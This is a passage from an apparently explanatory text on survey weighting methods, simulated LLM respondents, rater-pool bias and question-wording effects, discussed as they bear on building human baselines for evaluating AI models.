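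Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the sample. The pollster combines the survey with a reference dataset that represents the population, and fits a model that predicts which of the two each record came from. A record's weight is the predicted probability that it came from the reference data divided by the predicted probability that it came from the survey. If the reference data contain 500 users and 500 non-users, then 40% of the users in the combined file come from the reference data and 60% from the survey, so each user gets a weight of 0.4/0.6, or 0.667, as before. The method is more useful when there are many traits, because the model can find combinations that the pollster hadn't thought of.

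In matching, the pollster takes a representative target sample, pairs each person in it with the most similar survey respondent, and discards the remaining respondents. With a target of 250 users and 250 non-users, the pollster in the example keeps all 250 non-users and discards 500 of the 750 users. Matching works badly when some people in the target have no close match in the survey.

Multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP, starts from the answers instead. The pollster fits a model that predicts the answer from people's traits, uses it to estimate opinion in every combination of traits, and adds up the estimates by population share. What makes small groups manageable is partial pooling, which draws the estimate for a group towards what the model predicts from similar groups, and draws it further when the group has fewer respondents. Roughly,

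estimate = (n × group's own average + k × prediction) ÷ (n + k)

where n is the number of respondents in the group and k is the variance of answers within groups divided by the variance between groups. For a yes-or-no question with a within-group variance of 0.25 and groups that typically differ by 10 points, k is 0.25/0.01 = 25. If all five respondents in a small group find a reply acceptable and the model predicts 50%, the estimate is 58%. If all 500 respondents in a large group do, it is 98%.

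### Pew's tests against known figures

Pew has repeatedly tested opt-in samples by asking questions that government surveys or records already answer well. For *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (2016), Kennedy, Mercer and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to nine opt-in samples from eight vendors and to Pew's American Trends Panel. The average bias of the opt-in samples ran from 5.8 to 10.1 points, a wider range than in the summary by Eckman and colleagues. Pew's panel ranked fifth of the ten samples. It was the most accurate on topics unrelated to politics and civic life, with an average bias of 4.1 points, but its bias on political and civic topics was 13.4 points. Pew had recruited the panel at the end of a 20-minute telephone survey about politics, which probably put off people with little interest in the subject.

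The most accurate sample, labelled I, came from YouGov, which had selected and weighted respondents on internet use, voter registration, party and ideology as well as demographics. The sample still had the lowest bias when Pew replaced YouGov's weights with standard ones, so the way YouGov chose respondents must also have helped. Matching the population's demographics was a poor guide to accuracy, since the two least accurate samples matched them very well before weighting. Kennedy and colleagues point out that having the right number of Hispanic respondents does little good if they differ from other Hispanic people. In the opt-in samples they apparently did, because estimates for Hispanic adults were off by 15.1 points on average.

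With only nine samples, Pew couldn't separate the effect of weighting from that of recruitment. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, therefore held the samples fixed and varied the weighting. They bought more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in vendors and drew random subsamples of between 2,000 and 8,000 people. They weighted each subsample with raking, matching, propensity weighting and four combinations of these, once using demographics alone (age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region) and once adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times and measured the average bias on 24 benchmarks for each result. Without weights, the average bias was 8.4 points.

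| Method | Demographics, 2,000 people | Demographics, 8,000 people | Political traits added, 2,000 people | Political traits added, 8,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raking | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Propensity weighting | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Matching | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

No combination of methods brought the average bias below 6 points, so even the best weighting removed only about 30% of it. Demographic weighting removed less than a point, much as weighting by age did in the example. Adding the political traits removed a further 1.4 points on average, and the most complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. Quadrupling the sample cut the modelled margin of error for raking from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the bias unchanged. Pew Research Center explains that the margin of error for an opt-in sample has to rest on modelling assumptions, because nobody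 selected the respondents at random.

The effect of weighting varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. On political engagement, the bias fell from 22.3 to 10.6 points once the weights included political traits, partly because voter registration is closely related to voting. On personal finances, weighting made the results worse. Pew Research Center reports that the respondents were poorer but better educated than the public. Giving less weight to people with degrees corrected the education level but made the sample even poorer. A ratings baseline could go wrong in the same way. If a rating platform attracts older people who are unusually keen on AI, giving young people more weight to fix the age balance may well raise the share of AI enthusiasts, because the young raters may be even keener.

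Estimates of opinion moved too, although nobody knows their true values. Adding the political traits to the weighting lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, from 51% to 46%. On a question with two options, a five-point shift can change a model's similarity score by 0.05 without any change to the model or to any answer. Evaluators who use weighted polls should therefore at least report which traits the polls were weighted on.

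### Do complex methods help?

Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP, because it requires a separate model for every question. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), in *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis*, accepted their conclusion that variables matter more than methods, but thought they had missed that the reason to use complex methods is to include more variables. With raking, a pollster has to choose between using only the totals for each variable, which misses important combinations, and many combinations, which makes the weights very noisy. Partial pooling eases this tradeoff, so the pollster can include nearly everything relevant.

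Mercer replied that a typical Pew survey has around 90 questions that researchers need to analyse together, which makes the usual form of MRP impractical. He added that many researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from a well-known survey of Xbox users, in which MRP had corrected very unrepresentative answers. The correction worked because the survey recorded powerful predictors such as party and the researchers knew how these were distributed in the population. Pew had also tried random forests, a machine learning method that finds combinations of traits automatically. These had improved only marginally on raking with pairs of traits, and not at all when the traits were purely demographic.

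The two largely agree, and the practical objection has less force for evaluators than for pollsters. An evaluator can fit the same kind of model to each of OpinionQA's 1,498 questions automatically, and needs only the resulting distributions, not a dataset that others can analyse with one set of weights. But no model can correct for a trait the survey didn't ask about, so an evaluator who wants to correct for AI use has to include a question about it and find a good estimate of how many people in the population use AI.

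That estimate also has to be recent. YouGov warns against using old benchmarks to weight on traits that change, and for that reason generally avoids weighting on people's current party. AI use changes much faster than party loyalty. If the share of users has risen from 50% to 60% and the pollster still weights to 50%, the survey in the example will again show 65%, but the true figure will be 68%. Weighting on opinions about AI would be worse, because it would fix in advance part of what the baseline is supposed to measure.

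### Why the gap widened by 2021

By 2021, Pew had switched to recruiting its panel by post from random addresses, added volunteering and religion to its weights, and removed some members of overrepresented groups from the panel. It then compared three probability panels with three opt-in samples, each with about 5,000 people, on 28 benchmarks. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples, although all six used the same weighting scheme. The average error was at most 3.0 points for every panel and at least 5.0 for every opt-in sample.

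The probability panels achieved this even though only 3 to 7% of the people selected took part. They still overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples were within one point. Weighting on volunteering and voter registration evidently did not remove the panels' surplus of politically active people.

The opt-in samples were far less accurate for some groups than for others. The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, cover the 25 benchmarks available for separate groups.

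| Group | Average error, opt-in samples |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 11.2 points |
| Aged 30–64 | 7.5 points |
| Aged 65 and over | 2.6 points |
| Hispanic | 10.8 points |
| Black, not Hispanic | 7.2 points |
| White, not Hispanic | 5.8 points |

On the probability panels, no group's average error was above 3.8 points. If an evaluator buys an opt-in sample and finds that a model is furthest from the views of young or Hispanic adults, the reason may be that the sample is least accurate for those groups.

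Much of the error probably came from bogus respondents, who answer without regard to the truth and often claim to be young or Hispanic. Weighting doesn't help when the traits it uses are false, because everyone who claims to belong to an underrepresented group gets extra weight, including the impostors. According to Kennedy's *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*, better modelling can fix errors caused by an unusual but honest sample, but not errors caused by made-up answers.

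Sen and Lahiri (2024), in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, applied a more sophisticated method, propensity weighting, to the same three opt-in samples, with a probability panel as the reference. Across 12 yes-or-no benchmarks, the average errors rose slightly, from 8.7 to 9.1 points, 8.4 to 9.2 and 6.1 to 6.5. The comparison is a little unfair to the method, because their model used only five demographic traits and Pew's weights used more, but it provides no evidence that a more sophisticated technique would have reduced the errors in these samples.

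They had more success when they measured the error directly. Using two opt-in samples and two probability panels, they calculated the gap between the two kinds of sample on each question in each age group, then subtracted these gaps from the third opt-in sample's answers. The largest error fell from 22 points to 9. They then averaged the corrected results with those of the third probability panel, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. This barely helped with the full panel of almost 5,000 people, but the average error fell from 8.1 points to 4.7 when they used only 100 people from the panel, and from 4.5 to 3.3 when they used 500. Evaluators who can afford only a small probability sample might do the same, but they would need earlier surveys in which both kinds of sample answered the same questions, and these rarely exist for questions about a chatbot's behaviour.

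### PAIR: copying ratings

The methods so far assume that the researcher is estimating a percentage. In rating work, the result is often a dataset for training a model, and many training programs have no convenient place for weights. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, get round this by copying ratings. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication and has three steps:

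1. Divide the raters into groups and compute the poststratification weight of each group, its population share divided by its share of the raters.
2. Multiply all the weights by the same constant, so that they come close to whole numbers.
3. Round each weight, and add copies of the group's ratings until each rating appears that many times.

In the AI-user example, multiplying the weights 0.667 and 2 by 1.5 gives 1 and 3, so each user's rating would appear once and each non-user's three times.

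To test the method, Eckman and colleagues took 3,000 tweets, each with labels from 12 people for whether it was offensive and whether it was hate speech. They then imagined a population with equal numbers of two types of people. If 40% of the real raters had called a tweet offensive, type A people might do so with a probability of 30% and type B people with a probability of 50%. The researchers varied this shift from 5 to 30 points and simulated ratings for four training sets:

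| Training set | Type A ratings per tweet | Type B ratings per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each set and tested it on 500 other tweets. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of raters who had called it offensive. For offensive language, the models trained on the two unbalanced sets were worse calibrated, increasingly so as the two types of people differed more. The model trained on the PAIR set did about as well as the one trained on the representative set.

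Accuracy on yes-or-no labels, measured by the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms), hardly differed between the four sets. This makes sense because a model that lowers its probability from 80% to 70% still gives the same label. An evaluator who compares only majority labels may therefore not notice that a pool of raters is unrepresentative, even though using that pool to measure the distance between a model's distribution and the public's will give a wrong result.

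For hate speech, PAIR improved neither calibration nor accuracy, and over much of the range even the unbalanced sets gave better calibration than the representative one. Only 16.7% of the labels were positive, and for many tweets almost nobody had chosen "hate speech", so the probability for type A people was already at or near zero and couldn't go lower, while the probability for type B people kept rising. PAIR did help with both kinds of label on tweets that had divided the original raters fairly evenly.

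This test is encouraging, but its conditions were favourable because the two types were the only source of systematic disagreement and the researchers knew everyone's type. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that real raters differ in ways nobody has recorded. Some raters also misreport their traits. The researchers generated each training set only once for each size of shift, so chance may have affected the results. Copying ratings also adds no information. Six ratings used once and three used twice have an effective sample size of 12²/18 = 8, fewer than the nine ratings collected. For an evaluation baseline, where the aim is to compute a distribution, ordinary weights have the same effect as copies and don't need rounding.

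### When population figures or groups are missing

Computing a weight requires knowing the make-up of the target population. National statistics offices publish good figures on age, sex and education in many countries, but evaluators often want to describe the whole world or the users of one product.

Facebook's COVID-19 survey, which ran in more than 200 countries and territories, gives an idea of what weighting can do. Outside the United States, Barkay and colleagues weighted responses to United Nations figures for age and gender, and to regional totals they derived from population maps. They produced weights for 114 countries and territories, but in 44 places respondents were too few or too unevenly spread to adjust for region. The weights did not adjust for education, and even weighting to an accurate world total for education would do little to correct a sample in which most respondents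 from poor countries live in cities and speak English.

A company has better information about its own users than any statistics office does. Facebook first used internal data to weight the respondents to match its active users, without seeing anyone's answers. The universities that ran the survey sent it random identification numbers for the respondents, and it returned a weight for each. An AI company could do the same with its records of how often people use its chatbot and for what. Weighting with such records wouldn't remove every error. Bradley and colleagues found that the US version of the survey, with weights from the same programme, overstated vaccination by 17 percentage points.

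A group with no respondents cannot receive a weight. On days when nobody in some region or age group answered, Barkay and colleagues left the group out and scaled the weights to the remaining population, so the published figure describes a slightly different population from the one in its title. Merging the group with a similar one, or estimating its opinion with MRP, keeps the group in the estimate but assumes that the missing people think like those in the other groups. Some researchers fill such gaps with answers from language models, which requires a similar assumption.

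### What to do with three ratings per item

Empty groups are much more common in rating work than in national surveys. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that each item usually gets three to five raters. If a group makes up 13% of the pool and each item goes to three raters at random, the group is absent from 0.87³ = 66% of the items. An item needs 22 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group. The overall share for an item is also very uncertain. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that the usual variance formula applies to an item's raters too, so the standard error with three raters is 29 points when opinion is evenly split.

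An average over many items is easier to correct. Across 3,000 items with three ratings each, the group supplies about 1,170 of the 9,000 ratings, so the evaluator can weight these up or down if raters were assigned to items at random. But those 1,170 ratings might come from only 20 people, whose personal habits don't cancel out as those of 1,170 separate raters would. *Who and What?* (2026) repeats an earlier analysis of POPQUORN, a collection of ratings from online workers. The earlier analysis treated every rating as independent and found that Black raters' scores differed from those of the reference group by 0.18 points, with a standard error of 0.04. Once the model allowed each rater to be generally stricter or more lenient, the difference stayed the same but its standard error rose to 0.16, too large to rule out chance.

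Pandita and colleagues found a similar effect on comparisons between models. They simulated a model that matched the human ratings and another with 30% of its answers altered at random, then calculated how many human ratings an evaluator would need to tell the two apart. For a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, with accuracy measured against the majority label, the evaluator would need 500 ratings if the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 if it kept each batch with the people who had rated it. They recommend that evaluators consider using more raters per item and record which rater gave each rating, which is necessary for calculating the uncertainty correctly.

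Evaluators can also choose raters deliberately. With 12 raters per item, reserving three places for the 13% group ensures that it is always represented. Its members then get a weight of 0.13/0.25 = 0.52, everyone else gets a weight of 1.16, and the effective sample size is still about 11. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) give more of the human rating budget to groups whose answers an AI model predicts badly. In a test with politeness ratings, people aged 50 and over supplied an average of 12.2 ratings instead of 9.2, and the error for that group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 points. The average error over all age groups rose from 6.35 to 7.1 points because the extra ratings left less of the budget for other groups.

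An evaluator could use MRP to fill in the missing ratings by fitting one model to all the items, with a term for each item, rater and group, and predicting how the 13% group would have rated items that none of its members saw. This should work if the group differs from others by about the same amount on every item, but it works badly if the group reacts to particular items. Suppose its members are usually 10 points more likely than others to find a post offensive, but 60 points more likely when the post contains a coded insult that few outsiders recognise. If nobody from the group rated that post, the model will predict a gap of about 10 points. The estimate for the whole population will be only 6.5 points too low (0.13 × 50), but the estimate for the group will be 50 points too low, on the kind of post for which its ratings matter most. Adding information about the content of the posts would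 help if raters from the group had seen other posts with similar insults.

A more reliable option is to give some of the items to everyone. In DICES, a dataset on chatbot safety that Pandita and colleagues used, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, so a 13% group would have about 16 raters on every conversation. The same 43,050 ratings would have covered 14,350 conversations with three raters each, but evaluators need complete coverage only for a random subset of items. For example, they could have three ordinary raters judge each of 10,000 items, and have a well-chosen sample of 150 people all judge a random 200 of those items. The average difference between the two sets of ratings on the 200 items estimates the ordinary raters' bias, which the evaluators can subtract from the result for all 10,000. If the difference has a standard deviation of 30 points across items, the standard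 error of this correction is 30/√200, or about 2 points.

This approach worked for Sen and Lahiri, who also measured the bias instead of trying to infer it from people's traits. It corrects the overall average, and with enough items it could also correct the averages for broad types of content. The other 9,800 items still have only three ratings each, so their individual labels remain unreliable. The quality of the correction also depends on the 150 people behind it, so the evaluator still needs to recruit them carefully and weight their responses by traits that affect the ratings.

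## Can simulated respondents fill the gaps?

MRP can estimate how a missing group would have rated a post, but only from the raters' traits and their ratings of other posts. A language model can read the post itself, so an evaluator whose three raters include nobody from the 13% group might ask a model how members of that group would have rated it. A simulated respondent is a model prompted to answer as a person of a given description. Its answers are cheap. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, estimate that having GPT-5.4 answer a set of 27 questions 60,360 times, in the role of Singapore residents, cost about $300.

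The prompt usually describes one person and asks one question. For example, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) lists a person's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The researchers tell the model to predict how this person would answer, and accept only the letter or number of an option. The researcher repeats this for many descriptions and counts the replies like survey answers. A second kind of prompt asks for the probability of each option, which gives a distribution at once.

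The method became popular in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies. Its answers had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with human answers, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied less than people's and changed with the wording and timing of the prompt. Both studies used models that are now far out of date.

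### Individuals, totals and subgroups

Simulated respondents can match a population's answers while getting individuals wrong, so individual and population accuracy need separate tests. To test individual accuracy, Chen and colleagues compared four models with a simple baseline that picks the most common answer among real people with the same traits. They used 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The table shows how often each method picked the person's exact answer.

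| Method | US attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

Exact matches are a harsh test on a ten-point scale. Average error gives credit for near misses, and on the values questions it was 1.83 points for the best model and 1.74 for the table. But Chen and colleagues built the table from thousands of people's answers to the same questions. Evaluators rarely have that advantage, and they have no such table for a new question about a chatbot's behaviour.

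*Answering the persona, not the person* helps explain the weak results. In the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as simulated respondents, each based on one of 14,000 real Europeans. Their answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the matching person, but at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for people of that description. Real people's own answers correlated with the typical answer at 0.44. The models were estimating what such people usually think.

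That can distort estimated totals when the model gives one answer per person. If 60% of a group would say yes and the model gives every member the most likely answer, 100% of the simulated group says yes. Asking the model for a distribution of answers avoids this. In the US survey, Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the simulated and real distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The gap was between 0.06 and 0.09 with single answers and between 0.01 and 0.02 with distributions.

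*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two prompts on smaller groups. It used 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans, split into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested, either answered each question 20 times as a member of the group or estimated the group's distribution of answers directly. The direct estimate was closer to the human answers in 77% of cases. Its average Wasserstein distance from them, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09, compared with about 0.2 for the repeated answers.

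On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.09 is an error of 9 percentage points. A random sample of about 20 people has the same average error when opinion is evenly split, while a sample of three is off by 25 points on average. For a group with three respondents, the model's estimate could therefore be more accurate than the human data. But surveying more people reduces sampling error, while running the model again doesn't reduce its bias. The model was also less accurate for conservatives, with an error in the average answer about 6.5 points larger for very conservative groups than for moderates. GPT-4o-mini's training data may have included summaries of the survey, since the results came out before the training cutoff.

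In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) reached a less favourable result. They tested six models (three open-weight, none named in the text) on 15 questions from the World Values Survey in Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. They then drew small random samples of people from the same survey and checked whether each sample's average or the simulated average was closer to the full human average. The average of two people was closer in 60.8% of cases, that of 16 people in over 86%, and that of 128 people in 97.6%.

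Two features of the design favoured the human samples. The researchers created a persona for every combination of age, class, education, sex and country, but do not mention weighting the personas by how common each combination is. Without weighting, a rare combination would have counted as much as a common one. The researchers also drew the human samples at random from the benchmark itself, so these samples had no nonresponse bias relative to it. Sixteen volunteers from a rating platform would not match the benchmark as well.

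In both tests, a model could have reproduced published results from its training data. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, avoided this problem by registering GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before a survey in the Baltimore area began. The model received each simulated respondent's background and answers to 258 earlier questions. Its predicted averages had a median error of 6% of the scale, but some were far off. For example, it predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, compared with 37.5% in the survey.

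The results for subgroups are the most worrying for an evaluator who wants to fill in a missing group. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. When asked whether government or individuals should provide for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by under 5 points, while those simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by 74. Across all the questions, that model's gaps between groups were typically more than twice the real ones. A baseline with such answers would make a chatbot that treats liberals and conservatives alike seem far from the views of both.

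*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the answers doesn't solve this, but giving simulated members of the same party stable differences from one another helps. The researchers still don't consider a simulated public a substitute for a survey.

Models are better at predicting which questions will divide two groups than how large the gap will be. When questions in Baltimore were ranked by how much city and county residents differed, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.68 for Black and White residents and only 0.08 for conservatives and liberals, although conservatives and liberals differed so little that even two random halves of the human sample agreed weakly (0.35). Bafna and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which questions to ask people.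 Evaluators could do the same with rating items by sending those with predicted disagreement to more raters. A bad prediction would then waste some money, but the baseline would still contain only human ratings.

The evidence so far gives little reason to count on newer models doing better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Haiku 4.5. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and six smaller models on 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They measured the distance between each real person's set of answers and the closest simulated set. These distances were larger for every language model than for a simple statistical model that reproduces the share of each answer and the correlations between pairs of questions, though the researchers had fitted the statistical model to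 the same people. None of the tests described here includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Correcting the model with a small human sample

Rectification corrects a model's estimate for everyone by subtracting the model's error on the people who have answered. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of 10,000 people would call a chatbot's reply acceptable. The evaluator knows these people's traits but has answers from only 500 of them. For those 500, the model predicts 62%, but only 55% actually call the reply acceptable. The prediction for this group is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 60 − 7 = 53%.

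The result is lower than the 55% in the human sample because the model predicts 2 points more for the 500 than for everyone, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many people inclined to say yes. How far to trust that suggestion depends on the quality of the model. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, has a version that includes this as a number λ between 0 and 1:

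estimate = people's average in the sample + λ × (model's average for everyone − model's average in the sample)

With λ at 1, the estimate is 55 + (60 − 62) = 53%. With λ at 0.3 it is 54.4%, and with λ at 0 the model has no influence. The evaluator picks the λ that gives the smallest variance. If there are far more predictions than human answers, the effective sample size is then

number of people asked ÷ (1 − c²)

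where c is the correlation between the model's predictions and people's own answers. The gain therefore depends on accuracy for individuals, which is where models are weak. With the European study's correlation of 0.28, 500 people are worth about 543. A correlation of 0.5 would make them worth 667.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) found gains of this size in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They tested GPT-4o mini and three small open models on a question about diet and two about economics and politics, with 100 human answers for the correction. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35 to 86% of the true value, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. With the best λ, the error fell to between 3 and 5%, but the effective sample size rose by at most 14%. The average λ was only 0.05 to 0.3, so nearly all of the corrected estimate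 came from the 100 human answers. Setting λ to 1 made the estimates less precise than using those answers alone.

The correction works only if the 500 people represent the target population. In the earlier AI-user example, 65% of the public found a reply acceptable, but 72.5% of the respondents did. If a model predicts 60% for everybody, the correction adds 12.5 points and gives 72.5%, which leaves the survey's full 7.5-point error. A model that accounted for AI use, and was 10 points too low for both users and non-users, would lead to the correct 65%. But the evaluator would need representative answers from both groups to know that the errors were equal. The respondents must also have answered without a chatbot's help.

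For the same reason, rectification can't fill the gap when none of the 500 belongs to a group, since the correction then measures the model's error on other people. If the sample contains 65 members, as expected for a group that makes up 13% of the population, the standard error of their average is about 6 points, and the model will reduce it only slightly. Correcting the overall total can even make a group's estimate worse. When Krsteski and colleagues did this for the diet question, the error fell for six of the seven groups they checked but rose for women, from 4.6 to 7.3%.

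### When a model helps set its own standard

Simulated answers create a further problem when the baseline's purpose is to judge models. Suppose 50% of people would call a reply acceptable, while model A says 70% and model B says 40%. Model B is closer to the public. Now the evaluator uses model A to answer for people who are missing from the baseline, and its simulated respondents have the same bias:

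| Baseline | Share calling the reply acceptable | Model A's error | Model B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 50% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 30% simulated by model A | 56% | 14 points | 16 points |
| 50% simulated by model A | 60% | 10 points | 20 points |

The worse model ranks first once more than a quarter of the baseline answers are simulated. If model A supplied the whole baseline, its measured error would be zero regardless of what people think.

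This example is extreme, because a model may answer differently as a 60-year-old farmer than as itself. The circularity is strongest when the evaluator tests the same skill that produced the baseline, such as predicting what farmers think. Using another company's model to fill the gaps helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues found the same exaggeration of group differences in Anthropic's and Meta's models, so a baseline simulated by one company's model would probably favour the other's.

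If the human sample is representative, rectification makes the estimate equal the public's average in expectation, however biased the model is. A bad model only makes the estimate less precise. But rectification corrects only the quantities the evaluator applies it to. Individual simulated answers stay biased, as do estimates for any subgroup or single item for which no people were asked.

The human answers used for the correction must also be ones the model hasn't trained on, because its errors will be smaller on answers it has trained on than on new ones. With a budget of 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest bias by using 20% to train the model and 80% for the correction. An evaluator should likewise keep the baseline's human answers out of the training data of the models under test.

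### Hybrid panels

A hybrid panel is a group of people and models that answer surveys or rate texts together over time. *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for German social science. In one version, each person answers only part of a questionnaire and a model predicts the rest. The parts rotate between waves, so people eventually answer the questions the model filled in for them, and researchers can check how accurate its predictions were. They can then spend more of the budget on the people and questions the model predicts badly.

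The best argument for this design is that the researchers choose the gaps. Suppose 900 people face 60 questions in three blocks, and each person answers two blocks chosen at random, which makes the questionnaire a third shorter. Every question then has about 600 human answers, and the people who answered it differ from the other 300 only by chance. This meets the condition for rectification within the panel, which is much harder to meet when people are missing because they refused or never joined. The model can also use 40 of each person's answers, so it should predict the rest better than it could from demographics alone. If its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with people's answers, combining them with the 600 human answers would give estimates about as precise as 717 human answers alone.

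It is unclear how many of a person's answers a model needs to predict the rest. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small about 20, 50 or 80% of a person's answers and had them predict the others. They compared the models with a simple program that writes out each possible answer as a sentence and picks the one closest in meaning to something the person has already said. In a public survey on automated cars, all three models always beat the program. In an unpublished survey on light electric vehicles, none did with 20% of the answers, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash did with both 50% and 80%. The models may have seen the public survey during training, so the unpublished one is the better guide for new questions. Its results suggest that researchers could leave out a third of a questionnaire, but not four fifths.

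Recruitment may be the harder problem. In June 2026, Romberg and colleagues surveyed 1,201 German residents on Prolific, and 83% said they would probably join an ordinary panel, while 69% said so of a hybrid one. Those willing to join the hybrid panel had more positive attitudes towards AI, were more right-wing and were more often men. Randomly assigned blocks can't correct for people who never join, so a hybrid panel used to judge chatbots would probably overstate how much the public likes them.

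## How much do wording and question order change the answers?

Changing a single word in a question can change the answers, even with a perfectly representative sample. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked one sample of Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and a comparable sample whether it should allow them. In the first sample, 46% would forbid the speeches, while 62% of the second would not allow them. Forbidding and not allowing mean the same thing, so a model's measured distance from the public could change by 16 points depending on which version the evaluator used as the baseline.

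Pollsters now test for these effects with split-sample experiments. They divide respondents at random, give each half a different version of the question, and attribute any difference larger than chance would explain to the version.

### The four steps of answering

The four steps mentioned earlier (understanding, recall, judgement and response) go back to the psychologist Roger Tourangeau's work in the 1980s. To answer "How often does your chatbot give good advice?", a respondent has to decide whether a recipe counts as advice, think of some occasions, weigh them up, and choose between "often" and "sometimes". People rarely search their whole memory, so whatever comes to mind first strongly influences their judgement.

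Wording mainly affects how respondents understand a question and what they recall when answering it. The General Social Survey, a long-running US study, asks randomly chosen groups of its respondents about government spending in different words. In the mid-1980s, between 20 and 25% of respondents said the country spent too little on "welfare", while about 64% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Respondents understood both phrases, but each phrase made them think of different people and programmes.

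Question order acts on recall and judgement, because one answer supplies material for the next. In September 1997, Gallup asked half its respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then asked the same about Al Gore. The other half got the questions in reverse. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the share who said yes:

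| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points when comparing the ratings each man received when he was asked about first, and by 3 points when comparing those each received when he was asked about second. People apparently judged the second man partly by comparison with the first, which narrowed the gap.

The answer options affect the last step, choosing a response. A middle option attracts people who would otherwise have picked a side, and people who read a list tend to favour the options near the top. Asking people to agree or disagree with a statement causes agreement bias (acquiescence), a tendency to agree regardless of the statement's content. In a 1974 experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of another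 group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. These add up to about 117%, so at least about 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they got.

Opinion questions are more sensitive to changes in wording and order than factual ones, according to research cited in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023). This matters for baselines used to judge alignment, which consist mostly of opinions.

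### Screen design in rating work

Kern and colleagues looked for the same effects in ratings. They recruited 917 US raters on Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five screen designs. All the raters read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and each judged up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. Under each design, three raters judged every tweet.

| Screen design | Offensive | Hate speech |
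|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. A model that calls 59% of these tweets offensive would match the last group of raters but seem 7 points too strict compared with the first, even though both groups rated the same tweets using the same definitions.

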